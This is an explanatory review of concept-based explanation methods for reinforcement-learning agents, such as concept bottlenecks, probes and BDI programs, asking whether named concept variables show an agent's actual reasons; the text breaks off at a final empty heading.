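# Do concept-based explanations reveal an agent's reasoning or only label its internal variables?

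## What it means to explain an agent's decision by its concepts

Concept-based explanation methods describe how an AI model works in terms of properties people have names for, such as "the door is locked", "this x-ray shows a bone spur" or "the opponent will go left". Researchers developed these methods mainly on image classifiers. In the past few years they have also built them into agents, which are systems, such as game players and robots, that repeatedly receive observations and choose actions. Before each action, an agent built this way outputs a list of readable values about its surroundings, its opponents or its own next aim.

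The agent may have chosen its action based on the values in the list, or the list may only put readable names on internal variables whose role in the decision nobody has established. The list looks the same in both cases, so it doesn't by itself show that the values were the agent's reasons.

People want such lists because most agents compute long rows of unnamed numbers between observation and action. An agent's policy, the function from its observations to its actions, is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error against a numerical reward. In this field, a concept is a property with a human name that researchers either train a model to predict or find that it already predicts.

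### From observation to concept to action

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, set out the standard design, for image classifiers rather than agents. One of their models grades arthritis from knee x-rays. A function g turns the x-ray into ten clinical concepts (bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and so on), and a second function f turns the ten values into a grade. The image can influence the grade only through the concepts. Put an action in place of the grade and the same design gives a policy:

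action = f(g(o))

Here o is the observation, f is the action rule, and the part of the network that outputs g(o) is called the concept layer or concept bottleneck. The rule f can take any form, such as a table, a linear formula or another neural network. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a decision tree for a robot that stores groceries, heats bread and brews coffee. Its concept layer gives each property of the scene a value between 0 and 1. The tree compares one value at a time with a threshold, and the branch it ends on determines the skill the robot carries out next.

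A policy that sees only concept values cannot distinguish two situations with the same values, so its decisions depend heavily on which concepts the designer includes. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) states a natural condition: if the best action differs between two situations, at least one concept must differ as well. Its small example has four places in a ring, numbered 1 to 4, with a reward at 1 and 3. The concept "the number is even" separates the places with a reward from those without. The concept "the number is divisible by three" singles out place 3 but groups place 1, which has a reward, with 2 and 4, which do not. An agent that sees only the second concept chooses badly at place 1 and gets slightly less reward overall, 9.1 instead of 9.5. A concept set is complete if it contains everything in the observation that matters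 for the decision. Designers mostly choose concepts by hand, picking some, training a policy, checking its score and picking again.

When the set falls short, a designer can add a residual, an extra unnamed channel that carries information from the observation to the action rule beside the concepts:

action = f(g(o), r(o))

The residual lets the agent perform well when the list of concepts is incomplete, but it also lets the agent bypass the list. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) use concepts that stand for an agent's beliefs, such as whether a door is locked. They point out that a policy may come to rely entirely on the residual and ignore these beliefs. They therefore penalise the mutual information between the concepts and the residual, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other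 and is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent.

When concepts are separate variables, researchers can intervene on them by overwriting a variable with a chosen value and observing what the agent then does. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, for example, overwrite the value for whether a door is open in a small grid game, while the door itself stays as it was. Koh and colleagues state that they study a change to the model's predicted value and not a change in the world, and the two can have different effects. They suppose that swelling might accompany arthritis without causing it. A model could still use swelling to predict the arthritis grade, so overwriting its swelling value would change its prediction, but draining the real knee would not change the arthritis. An intervention is thus evidence about the model. If the policy has a residual, f receives the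 overwritten value together with an unchanged r(o), so any information r(o) carries about the door still reaches the action rule.

### Training, labels and probes

Most concept policies learn by minimising a loss with two parts:

L = L_task + λ · L_concept

The task part falls as the agent earns more reward. The concept part measures the gap between the predicted concepts and their true values. It is typically a squared error for quantities and a cross-entropy (a penalty on giving the right category a low probability) for categories. The weight λ sets how much the concept part counts relative to the task part, and as λ approaches zero, the result becomes an ordinary network. Oguntola and colleagues add their penalty on overlap between beliefs and residual as a third term.

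If both parts train the whole network at once, the concept variables are trained both to match their labels and to help earn reward. This is one cause of leakage, which is information in a concept variable beyond what its name describes. Some researchers separate the two kinds of training. Ye and colleagues alternate between training g on labelled examples and training f on reward with g frozen. Oguntola and colleagues use only the error on the labels to update the network that predicts an agent's own beliefs.

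Training a network to predict named concepts requires the true value of each concept. In a simulated world, these values can usually be read from the program. Ye and colleagues extract them from the source code of three simple games and from the memory of an Atari boxing game. Joint training in their five games took between one and fifteen million labels per game, far more than people could provide, and much of their work is on reducing that number to 5,000 or fewer. They also tried using GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, to provide the labels. Wen and colleagues have a newer vision-language model, such as GPT-5.1, answer yes or no for each concept on each training image, and the robot then runs without that model. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses no labels for the concept variables. Its network learns a few variables from which it can reconstruct the agent's observation,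 and people name each variable afterwards by working out what it tracks.

A different approach takes a finished network with no concept layer and trains a probe, a small model that reads a property out of the network's internal activity. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure, which is to run the network, record its activity at some layer, and train a classifier to predict the property from the recording. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, do this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. One of their concepts gives, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never". They get the labels by playing the episode to its end and recording what happened. Their probes are linear, meaning that the score for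 each class is a weighted sum of the activity values. Unlike a concept layer, which represents its concepts at least partly because it was trained to, the Sokoban agent was never trained to represent this concept, so a successful probe is a discovery about the network.

### A robot game of tag

*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) presents one of the first concept policies for agents and tests it on a game of tag. Tag is a good running example because its concepts range from simple geometry to guesses about what the other side is trying to do.

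Two equal teams of two, three or five robots share an arena, where one team attacks a goal and the other defends it. A robot can tag an opponent that is close by and in front of it, which takes the opponent out of play. The attackers win if any of them reaches the goal, and the defenders win if they tag every attacker or time runs out. Each robot observes the position, velocity, orientation and tagged status of all the others, and it can accelerate forwards or backwards, turn left or right, or tag.

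Only the defenders learn. They gain reward for tagging and winning, and lose reward for missing tags, facing away from opponents, getting tagged and losing the game. The attackers follow scripted strategies. Before each game, their team draws one of three with equal probability: sweep up the left side, sweep up the right side, or act at random. Each attacker then adds some noise of its own. The researchers trained the defenders in simulation and, for the two-a-side game, also ran the trained policies on four small wheeled robots in an arena six feet square.

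The defenders' concept layer predicts up to five concepts.

| Concept | What the true value records | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Whether an opponent is within 0.8 map units and within 36 degrees of where the robot is facing | Yes or no, for each opponent |
| Strategy | Which strategy the attacking team drew | Left, right or random |
| Target | Which opponent this defender should pursue | One of the opponents |
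| Orientation | The relative angle to each opponent | A number for each opponent |
| Position | The relative distance to each opponent | A number for each opponent |

Range, Orientation and Position describe the layout of the arena and can be calculated from a single observation with a little arithmetic. No single observation contains Strategy, so the defender has to infer it from how the attackers move. Of the five concepts, Strategy is the closest to a belief about what opponents intend.

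Target is the closest thing to an intention of the defender's own. In Bratman (1987), the standard philosophical account of planning, intentions are elements of partial plans that organise what an agent does over time. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, made this idea precise enough for artificial agents by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. Target has such a condition. Its true value starts as the closest attacker and changes only once someone has tagged that attacker, a rule the researchers introduced so that a defender midway between two attackers would not keep switching. But this commitment is part of the labelling rule. The concept loss rewards a defender for predicting which attacker the rule selects, not for chasing that attacker. Whether the defender chases it depends on how f uses the value.

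Zabounidis and colleagues trained two versions of the policy. In the version without a residual, the action rule receives only the five concepts, which take up 13 numbers in the two-a-side game. In the version with a residual, it receives three of the concepts (Range, Strategy and Target), which take up 9 numbers, and a residual of 23 unnamed numbers that a normalising step keeps roughly uncorrelated with the concepts. The versions therefore differ in their concepts as well as in the residual, which matters for any comparison between them. In both, the action rule is itself a neural network.

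Zabounidis and colleagues call the policy without a residual "hard" and the one with a residual "soft". In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) and *CBM-Bench* (2026), the same words describe the concept values. A hard model passes on only yes or no, and a soft one passes on a graded number such as 0.83. The tag policy without a residual is hard in the first sense but soft in the second, because its action rule receives graded numbers. Claims about hard models in the image literature, such as the claim that they cannot leak, therefore do not carry over to it. Describing policies as "with" or "without a residual" and values as "graded" or "binary" avoids the confusion.

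### Intentions in a shared kitchen

A more recent system, described in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026), predicts a partner's intentions instead of an opponent's. The agent plays with partners it has never met in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver onion soup together. Its concepts have the form "intends to pick up an onion from the pile" or "intends to put an onion in the pot". There are 11 such actions, and distinguishing between the different pots, piles and counters gives 44 concepts. A network computes a probability for each concept from the history of observations.

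Ni and colleagues define the partner's true intention at any moment as the next thing the partner picks up, puts down or delivers, and a prediction is correct if it matches. They explicitly assume that partners do not change their minds halfway and that they control the game well enough to do what they mean to do. A partner who sets off for the onions and then turns back for a plate is therefore counted as having intended to get the plate all along. The procedure derives this label from the partner's later behaviour and never examines the partner's internal states.

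The concepts, which are predicted intentions, also have an unusual role in the agent. They determine which policy it uses, and that policy then selects the individual moves. The agent has several complete policies, each of which learned to cooperate with one group of similar partners. For each group, a network predicts the intentions a member of that group would have, and one more network covers all the groups. The agent adds up how far each group's predictions have diverged from the general network's over the game so far, and it uses the policy for the group with the smallest total.

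### Three questions about a concept prediction

In the modest sense that fits these systems, the reasoning behind a decision consists of the considerations from which the agent computed the action and the rule that combined them. This definition doesn't involve consciousness or whether the action was good. Philosophers draw a related distinction between normative reasons, which favour or justify an action, and motivating reasons, which the agent takes to favour it and which guide the agent in acting (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reasons for Action*). If a defender attempts a tag at every step, the fact that an attacker is in range can justify a tag but plays no part in producing it. An explanation that cited Range would sound right but would not be faithful, because a faithful explanation matches how the decision was actually made.

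People often run together three questions about a concept prediction that need separate answers.

Comparing a concept's predicted values with the true ones on new observations shows how accurate the predictions are. Koh and colleagues call this measure "concept accuracy" and report it separately from accuracy on the task. They treat it as a precondition for useful interventions, because overwriting a variable called "bone spur" means little if the variable does not track bone spurs. They also caution that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can still score well if the test data are skewed in the same way as the training data.

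A concept's accuracy does not show whether the action depends on it. Koh and colleagues describe a network that predicts the concepts on one branch and the answer on another. Even if its concept predictions were perfect, overwriting them would not change the answer. In a policy without a residual, everything that reaches the action passes through the concept layer, so the action cannot bypass the layer as a whole, but the action rule may still give a particular concept, such as Range, no weight. For probes, accuracy is even weaker evidence of dependence. Belinkov asks whether a model uses the information that a probe finds in it, and notes that early work largely assumed it does. Bush and colleagues accordingly make "confirm behavioral dependence" a separate step after probing. An action can also depend on an inaccurate concept. A defender might misjudge the attackers' strategy half the time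 but always act on its judgement. Its Strategy value would then help explain the defender's actions even when it was wrong about the attackers.

If overwriting Strategy with "left" reliably changes where the defenders go, the action depends on that concept, but people may still be unable to state the rule connecting the two. In the robot kitchen of Wen and colleagues, a person can read off which comparisons led to "open the door" and in what order. In the five-a-side tag game without a residual, by contrast, a neural network takes in 28 concept numbers and outputs an action. Each intervention shows what the agent would have done with different values, but a collection of such cases is not yet a rule that a person could write down.

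## The view that an agent forced to act on its concepts shows its reasons

One view is that the design of a concept policy mostly settles this question in advance. If the policy has no residual, the agent computes its action from the concept values alone. Each value represents the concept it is named after. Reading the values therefore shows what the decision was based on, and overwriting one shows what the agent would have done if it had judged that concept differently. Nobody has to reconstruct the reason afterwards, because it was an input to the calculation.

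Koh and colleagues argue this way about image classifiers. They imagine a radiologist who wants to know why a model graded a knee as severely arthritic, and whether it took the joint space to be too narrow. In an ordinary network, a probe may find "narrow joint space" in the internal activity, but they call such interpretations "suggestive but fraught". It is unclear how to change only this concept in the activity, so it is hard to test whether the concept affected the grade. With a concept layer, the radiologist can overwrite the number for that concept and see the new grade. This gives a counterfactual explanation, that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis if it had not taken the joint space to be narrow.

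Zabounidis and colleagues extended the argument to agents. They write that an expert can examine the concept layer to understand which concepts the policy used. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) makes a similar claim about teams of agents, whose concept policies "distill agent decisions into human-understandable concepts".

### What correcting the concepts did

The argument would matter little if concept models performed badly or their variables did not track the concepts. Koh and colleagues tested for both problems on two tasks. The first used 36,369 knee x-rays, with a four-level severity grade and the ten clinical concepts. The second used 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

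On the x-rays, the best concept models had a typical error of 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. On the birds, the best concept model named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. The concept layers got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, while linear probes on the ordinary network got about 9% wrong.

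A simulated expert then corrected the model by replacing predicted concept values with true ones. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped on the birds, but a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. This is evidence for the view, because true values improve the output only if the second half of the model responds to the variables roughly as their names suggest. However, the simulated expert never makes a mistake, so a human expert's corrections would probably help less.

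The result also depended on how the model was trained. When Koh and colleagues trained the x-ray model jointly and gave the concept loss very little weight, putting in the true concept values made the grades slightly worse. If grading is more accurate with the wrong value for "bone spurs" than with the right one, the rest of the model is not using that variable as a measure of bone spurs.

In another experiment they pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, matching each species to one kind of background in training and shuffling the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network then got the species wrong 62.7% of the time, and the concept models between 48% and 50%. So the concept layer changed what the decision was based on, not only how people could describe it. But the concept models still did much worse than on the original photographs, and their concept error rose from 3% to about 7%,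 which suggests that the background also affected the concept variables.

The x-ray task suits the argument unusually well. Radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade, so people already know roughly what rule the model should learn. A defender in the game of tag has no such rule to copy. Reinforcement learning finds whatever rule earns reward, and the names of the inputs only partly constrain how that rule uses them.

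### Programs whose rules mention beliefs and goals

The view is plainly true of one older family of agents, belief-desire-intention programs, which were inspired by Bratman's account of planning. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes how they work. Beliefs are the program's information about its surroundings, desires are its objectives, and intentions are the course of action it has currently chosen. The program stores each of these separately. On every cycle it reads new events, generates options, adds the ones it selects to its intentions and carries out the next action. It then drops any intention that it has fulfilled or that has become impossible. The options come from a library of plans, each with a triggering event, a precondition and a body of actions or subgoals.

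Their example is an air-traffic system that was then on trial at Sydney airport. One of its agents works out the order in which aircraft should land. It keeps to that order until it believes that all of them have landed, or until it no longer believes that the next one can arrive on time. A change in the wind alone does not make it reconsider. Unlike the rule against switching targets in the game of tag, which belonged to the labels, this commitment is part of the mechanism that selects the agent's actions, so "it is keeping to the schedule" describes what the program is doing.

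Dennis and Oren (2021), in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, give a program for a Mars rover that is short enough to state in full:

- If a message asks for a sample, adopt the goal of being at the location.
- If the terrain is safe, the rover is at the start and it has that goal, drive to the waypoint.
- If the terrain is safe, the rover is at the waypoint and it has that goal, drive to the location and adopt the goal of taking a sample.
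- If the rover is at the location and has the goal of taking a sample, drill.

The rover drilled because the last rule applied, and that rule applied because the program held the belief "at the location" and the goal "take a sample". The third rule had added both, and it could run only because the program also believed that the terrain was safe. That belief came from a sensor report. The explanation ends there because the report originated outside the program.

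This explanation would be correct even if a belief were false. The third rule adds "at the location" in the same step that issues the command to drive. If the wheels slipped and no sensor report corrected the belief, the rover would drill in the wrong place because it believed it had arrived.

When an agent has several ways to reach a goal, an explanation must also cover why it chose one over the others. The agent in Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues (2022), *Why Bad Coffee?*, wants coffee and can get it from a kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. An algorithm collects the condition that made the chosen option available, the failed conditions of the unavailable options, and the agent's preference for the chosen option over any others that were available. The explanation might be that the agent went to the shop because it had money, the colleague was out, and it prefers the shop's coffee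 to the kitchen's. All of this comes from the program and a record of its run. According to the review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), the reasoning is already in symbols, so an explanation can be produced by selecting beliefs and goals from a log. Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* likewise uses the plans' triggers and conditions and a trace of the run.

Explanations need to be selective because even small programs can produce long ones. In Winikoff (2026), *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, one goal, three beliefs and two preferences explain why the coffee agent fetched its own staff card, but only two of these six factors explain why it did so instead of borrowing a colleague's. Winikoff also showed 104 people the behaviour of a pancake robot and a rescue drone, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly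 more trust than none. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who read nothing. The explanations came directly from the agents' goals and plans, so an explanation can be faithful without increasing trust. The view is about what produced the action, so whether people trust the agent is a poor test of it.

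### Predicting what a rescuer will do next

A programmer wrote the rover's rules by hand. Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021), in *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, keep the division into beliefs, desires and actions but replace one part with a neural network. Their system watches a person play and predicts where the person means to go next. It has three parts:

1. The belief model updates a map of what the person takes to be at each place in the building. It follows fixed rules: whatever the person sees goes onto the map as certain, and the certainty then fades.
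2. The desire model takes the map and predicts the place the person intends to reach. This is the neural network.
3. The action model takes the map and the intended place and works out the next move. It is A\*, a standard search algorithm for finding short paths.

They had a good reason for using rules in two of the three parts. They explain that if all three were networks trained together, nothing would make the middle output correspond to an intention. In their design, that output has to be a location because A\* treats it as a destination.

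Training the desire model was difficult because nobody can observe an intention directly. Oguntola and colleagues first sampled plausible destinations, favoring nearer ones, and ran A\* to find the move each would lead to. They then trained a second network to infer the destination from the map and the move. They applied this network to the human recordings to estimate probable intentions, which they combined with the place the person went to next.

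The recordings came from 75 runs of a rescue mission in the video game Minecraft. Players had ten minutes to treat 34 victims in a damaged building. Ten victims were in critical condition. They were worth 30 points instead of 10, took twice as long to treat, and died after five minutes. The experimenters did not tell some players about this trade-off, or did not tell them that a beep meant a victim was nearby.

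Oguntola and colleagues placed a layer inside the desire model and aligned it with ten concepts. Four were periods of mission time, three covered what the experimenters had told the player, and three covered whether a door or opening, a critical victim, or another victim was in view. The method, concept whitening, removes the correlations between the layer's outputs, then rotates the outputs so that each concept has an axis that responds strongly to examples of it.

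| Concepts aligned | Correct predictions of the next destination |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| All ten | 84.0% |
| Clock and field of view (seven) | 69.2% |
| Field of view only (three) | 41.2% |

The rise from 73.0% to 84.0% goes against the common expectation that readable models predict less well. The fall to 41.2% shows how much the result depends on which concepts are chosen, since the model predicted far worse with three bad ones than with none. The test set was a fifth of the runs, about 15, so the percentages are imprecise, but a loss of thirty points is unlikely to be due to chance.

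It is less clear whether the concepts explain the predictions. A simple decision tree could use the concept activations to tell, with 93% accuracy, whether the model was predicting a critical victim, another victim or an opening. This shows that the concepts and predictions are closely associated, but not that changing a concept would change the prediction. The researchers left such counterfactuals to future work. The network also has connections that bypass the concept layer, carrying detail from its early layers to its late ones. Its input, the map, contains neither a clock nor a record of what the player knew, so the network can only infer concepts about time and the player's knowledge from indirect signs, such as how much of the building the player has explored.

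Even a perfect explanation here would explain only an observer's prediction about a person. Oguntola and colleagues say that an observer uses the framework to infer mental states, and that their purpose is not to train an agent to perform a task. If the strongest concept behind a prediction is "does not know what the beep means", the observer has a reason to expect the player to walk past a door, but the player may have walked past for some other reason. The concept also does not explain anything the observer does. An assistant built on this system might tell the player what the beep means, and an explanation of that advice would have to include the rule the assistant uses to decide when to speak.

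### What the argument assumes

The rover's program and the rescue model both use the words "belief" and "goal", but a reader can trace every step from those words to the action only in the rover's program. Five assumptions account for the difference.

1. Every route from the observation to the action runs through the concepts. This is true of f(g(o)) and of the rover. A residual breaks it, and so do the connections around the concept layer in the rescue model.

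2. Each variable carries only its concept. In the rover's program, "the terrain is safe" is either present or absent, which leaves no room for anything else. A graded number from a trained network has plenty of room, and *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) argues that the learned concepts do not correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

3. People can follow the action rule. Zabounidis and colleagues concede that their concepts "do not provide full transparency" into how the policy decides. Hand-written rules are no guarantee either. Dennis and Oren built their dialogue system because working through the plans and subplans of a real program, while keeping track of its internal state, is difficult.

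4. A variable called "belief" or "intention" stands for a state of the agent and not only for a fact about the game. In the game of tag, a prediction of Strategy becomes something like a belief if the defender acts as though it were true. Target becomes something like an intention only if it guides the chase, in the way that the rover's goal of taking a sample is a condition in the rule that makes it drill.

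5. Memory adds no hidden route. An x-ray model gives one answer and stops, but an agent acts again and again and may carry information forward. Suppose the action rule has a memory m of its own, so that action = f(g(o), m). The agent could then act differently on two occasions with identical concept values, and the current list would not show why. The tag policies avoid this by placing their memory before the concept layer. In the version without a residual, whatever a defender remembers about the attackers' movements can affect its action only by changing a concept value.

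An explanation doesn't require a complete set of concepts. An agent that lacks an important concept may decide badly, as the one in the ring of four places did, but its decisions can still depend only on the few concepts it has.

But poor performance pushes designers and training algorithms to break the first two assumptions. With all five concepts and no residual, the defenders in two-a-side tag won 83% of their simulated games. When Zabounidis and colleagues left out Orientation and Position, the defenders won 23%. Adding a residual to the remaining three concepts raised this to 51%, so a designer who cared about winning would add one.

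Joint training can have a similar effect without anyone choosing it, because leakage lets the concept variables carry some of the information that the concept list omits. In Koh and colleagues' bird task, models that learned the concepts first and the species afterwards had a species error rate of 24.3%. Joint training reduced this to 19.9%, closing most of the gap to the ordinary network, and Koh and colleagues note that it can modify the concepts to improve performance. The concept error rate was, if anything, slightly lower with joint training, at 3.1% instead of 3.4%, so checking concept accuracy alone would not have revealed that the variables carried extra information.

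## The view that a concept prediction is only a name until its role is tested

Sceptics treat the name of a concept variable as an unproven claim. When designers call a number that a network outputs "Strategy", readers assume that it plays the same role for the agent as a judgement about strategy would for a person. The designers chose the name, so it is not evidence that the number plays that role.

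This worry is much older than concept layers. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) mocked several bad habits of AI researchers, including his own. One was the "wishful mnemonic". A mnemonic here is the name a programmer gives a piece of code as a reminder of what it is for. Ireson-Paine explains in a later commentary that a wishful one describes what the programmer would like the code to do instead of what it does. McDermott's examples were UNDERSTAND and GOAL. He wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND "is (until proven innocent) merely begging the question", a passage Mitchell (2021) quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

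A program can do fairly well on this test. If we rename the four-rule Mars rover's belief "at the location" to G1 and its goal "take a sample" to G2, its last rule becomes "if G1 and G2, drill". A reader can still work out that G2 appears only after the rover receives a request for a sample, and that the rover never drills without G2, which is much of what people mean by a goal of taking a sample. The reader would also notice that G1 at first records an order to drive rather than an arrival, which the old name hid.

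Mitchell found wishful mnemonics throughout the AI of her own time. For example, a lead researcher on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had remarked that it "thought it would win" only towards the end of a game. Mitchell argues that such phrases, even if they are meant as shorthand, shape how experts think about their systems. She extends the point to benchmarks. One with "reading comprehension" in its title measures a narrow version of that skill, and a model may score well on it by exploiting statistical shortcuts. The term "strategy accuracy" also suggests more than it measures, which is how often an output matches a label.

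### Renaming Strategy and Target

In the two-a-side game of tag, call Strategy G3 and Target G4, and describe only what training and testing have established about them.

G3 is a group of three numbers that one network computes from what the defender has observed so far. In simulation, it identifies the script the attackers drew about 93% of the time. A second network, the action rule, then takes G3 and ten other numbers as input. This description doesn't include what the opponents intend. One of the attackers' three scripts is to act at random, which is hardly a strategy. Zabounidis and colleagues included it so that defenders would learn to pursue individual attackers instead of waiting near the goal.

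G4 is a pair of numbers that agrees about 80% of the time with the designers' rule for labelling one of the attackers. The word "target" suggests that the defender is pursuing this attacker, but pursuit is not part of this description, and nobody has shown it so far.

There is better evidence for what both variables track than there was for McDermott's main loop. Nobody had tested whether UNDERSTAND tracked anything, whereas tests on new games support the claim that G3 tracks the attackers' script. But removing the variables' names also removes any account of what the action rule does with the numbers.

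### Having a reason and acting on it

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 essay that opens *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), the philosopher Donald Davidson describes the same gap in people. He asks what makes a reason the one for which someone acted. What he calls a primary reason combines a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind with a belief that this action is of that kind. Someone might want to lose weight, think that exercise will do it, and exercise, yet really be exercising to please a friend. We can say they exercised because they wanted to lose weight only if, among other things, that reason caused them to exercise.

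Another of Davidson's examples is a driver approaching a turn who knows that he ought to signal, knows that he can do so by raising his arm, and raises it. The driver had a reason to raise his arm, but these facts do not establish that he raised it for that reason. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which motive led to the poisoning.

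The distinction applies to artificial agents even if they lack attitudes in Davidson's full sense. Two defenders could have the same concept layer g but different action rules f. One heads for whichever side it predicts for Strategy. The other ignores Strategy and uses Position and Orientation to head for the nearest attacker. When the attackers sweep up the left, both defenders predict "left" and go left, but the prediction helped produce the movement only in the first.

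Concept accuracy cannot tell these two defenders apart, for a simple reason:

accuracy = the share of observations o for which g(o) matches the label

This formula does not include the action rule f, so two policies with the same g have the same accuracy on any fixed set of observations, whatever they do with the concepts. Raising accuracy from 93% to 100% would therefore not show whether a policy uses the concepts to choose its actions.

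A defender that ignores Strategy is plausible. When Zabounidis and colleagues trained policies on Orientation and Position alone, the defenders won 80% of simulated two-a-side games, compared with 83% for policies trained on all five concepts. A policy can therefore win nearly as often without Strategy, though this doesn't show that the five-concept policy ignores it.

The games with real robots produced a case even closer to Davidson's. The comparison policy, which had no concept layer, drove in circles and kept trying to tag, whatever the other team did. It still won 35% of its games, more than either kind of concept policy won without corrections. An attacker in range gave the robot a reason to tag, but it would have tried anyway, so an accurate "in range" display would not have explained why it did.

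Davidson also points out that what people later call the reason was often only one consideration among many when the agent acted. An action rule with 13 inputs combines them all, so "it went left because of Strategy" may single out one contributor from several. He also notes that being a cause is not enough to make something the reason for which an agent acted. Leakage could produce such a case in a concept policy. If the Strategy numbers also carried, in their decimals, a trace of how close the nearest attacker is, and the action rule responded only to that trace, the action would depend on the variable called Strategy but not on anything about strategy.

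### What the labels reward

Sceptics also object that the concept loss trains a concept variable to match labels for what is true, rather than for what the agent believes. Davidson remarks that your stepping on my toes explains why I step on yours only if I believe you did it, and that this belief explains my action whether it is true or false. A report of an agent's beliefs should therefore give the beliefs the agent acts on, including false ones.

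In a policy with a residual, a concept output can describe the world correctly but misstate what the agent acted on. Suppose a door is open and the concept output is "open", but the residual carries outdated information that the door is locked, so the agent takes the long way round. Training counts the output as correct because it matches the actual state of the door. The concept loss would penalise the network for outputting "locked", even though that output would have explained the detour.

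However, a network can only predict the truth from what it has observed. With an ordinary cross-entropy loss, the best possible output is the probability of each label given the observations. Before the attackers have moved, that would be about one third for each script. The tag policy uses a variant called focal loss, which gives more weight to hard cases, so its outputs may not be exact probabilities. Like a belief, such an output depends on evidence and can be mistaken, but the agent may act on something else.

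The labels for Target come from a rule the designers wrote, so they may not match the attacker a defender is actually chasing. If a defender had learned to chase whichever attacker is nearest the goal, and its Target output correctly identified that attacker, the concept loss would often count the output as an error. The 20% error on Target is therefore hard to interpret. The network may have failed to follow the rule, or it may have registered an aim of the defender's own that differs from the rule.

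Joint training ties the concept variables more closely to the agent's actions but risks leakage. Training them only on the labels makes their names more reliable, but that part of the training doesn't ensure that the output reflects what the agent acts on.

Bush and colleagues avoided part of the problem by taking their Sokoban labels from the agent's own later moves. A successful probe therefore finds information about what the agent will do, but the agent might never use that information.

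### Visible concepts, hidden connections

Even if the action does depend on the concepts, a reader of the list may not know how. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) calls this causal opacity, the difficulty of understanding the causal structure behind a model's decisions. The paper describes it in terms of three kinds of questions a user might be able to answer. Observational questions are about how a feature and the output are related, interventional questions are about what happens if someone fixes the feature at a given value, and counterfactual questions are about what the model would have predicted in a particular case if the feature had been different. A model is causally transparent to users who can answer interventional and counterfactual questions about its behaviour.

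De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguish this from semantic opacity, where a model bases its decisions on features that mean nothing to the user. They define both relative to a particular user, so the same model may be opaque to a pilot and transparent to its programmer. Concept layers address semantic opacity by replacing pixels and unnamed numbers with concepts such as "smoking" or "joint space", but they don't show how these concepts produce one another and the decision.

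A model can be transparent in either sense and still be wrong about the world. Dominici and colleagues imagine a model that infers smoking from lung cancer and a heart attack from smoking. In reality, smoking causes lung cancer, but the model may still predict well, and a user who knows its rule understands its decisions.

They criticize the standard concept bottleneck for treating concepts as independent and as direct causes of the output. In a model that sets insurance premiums, overwriting "smoking" would then leave every predicted health condition unchanged, although smoking affects health. The same problem arises in the game of tag, where Range follows from distance and angle but the concept layer outputs all three in parallel. If someone overwrites Position to place an attacker right beside the robot, Range can still be "no". The action rule then receives a combination that the game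 would not produce, so its response is a poor guide to what the robot would have done if the attacker had been closer.

The concepts do affect one another over several time steps, because each action changes what the robot sees next and therefore its next predictions. On the real robots, Zabounidis and colleagues found that correcting every concept except Strategy led to wins in 60% of games, compared with 80% when they corrected only Orientation and Position. Part of their explanation is that correcting Range and Target made the Strategy predictions worse. They ran only about 20 games per policy, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, nobody could have predicted or ruled out such an effect by reading the list of concepts. The researchers concede that the concepts fall short of full transparency, and make the more modest claim that an expert can see which information feeds the policy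 and how it might influence behaviour.

Dominici and colleagues propose a remedy for classifiers, a model that learns a graph of arrows between concepts. Its training favours few arrows and no loops. During training, the model keeps two copies of each concept, one as a cause and one as an effect. Afterwards it links the copies into chains, so a user can trace a prediction back through several named steps. Fixing the value of "smoking" now changes the health conditions that depend on it, and through them the premium. Fixing the value of a condition as well blocks smoking's influence along that path. Dominici and colleagues report that the model generalises as well as causally opaque ones.

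A sceptic can apply McDermott's test to the remedy too. Each concept in the graph receives input from its named causes and from a hidden factor of its own, which Dominici and colleagues describe as "latent, uninterpretable information". The copies of concepts that serve as causes are long vectors instead of single values. The graph shows which concepts feed into which others, but the arrows may carry information that the concept names don't describe.

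### What a forced route adds

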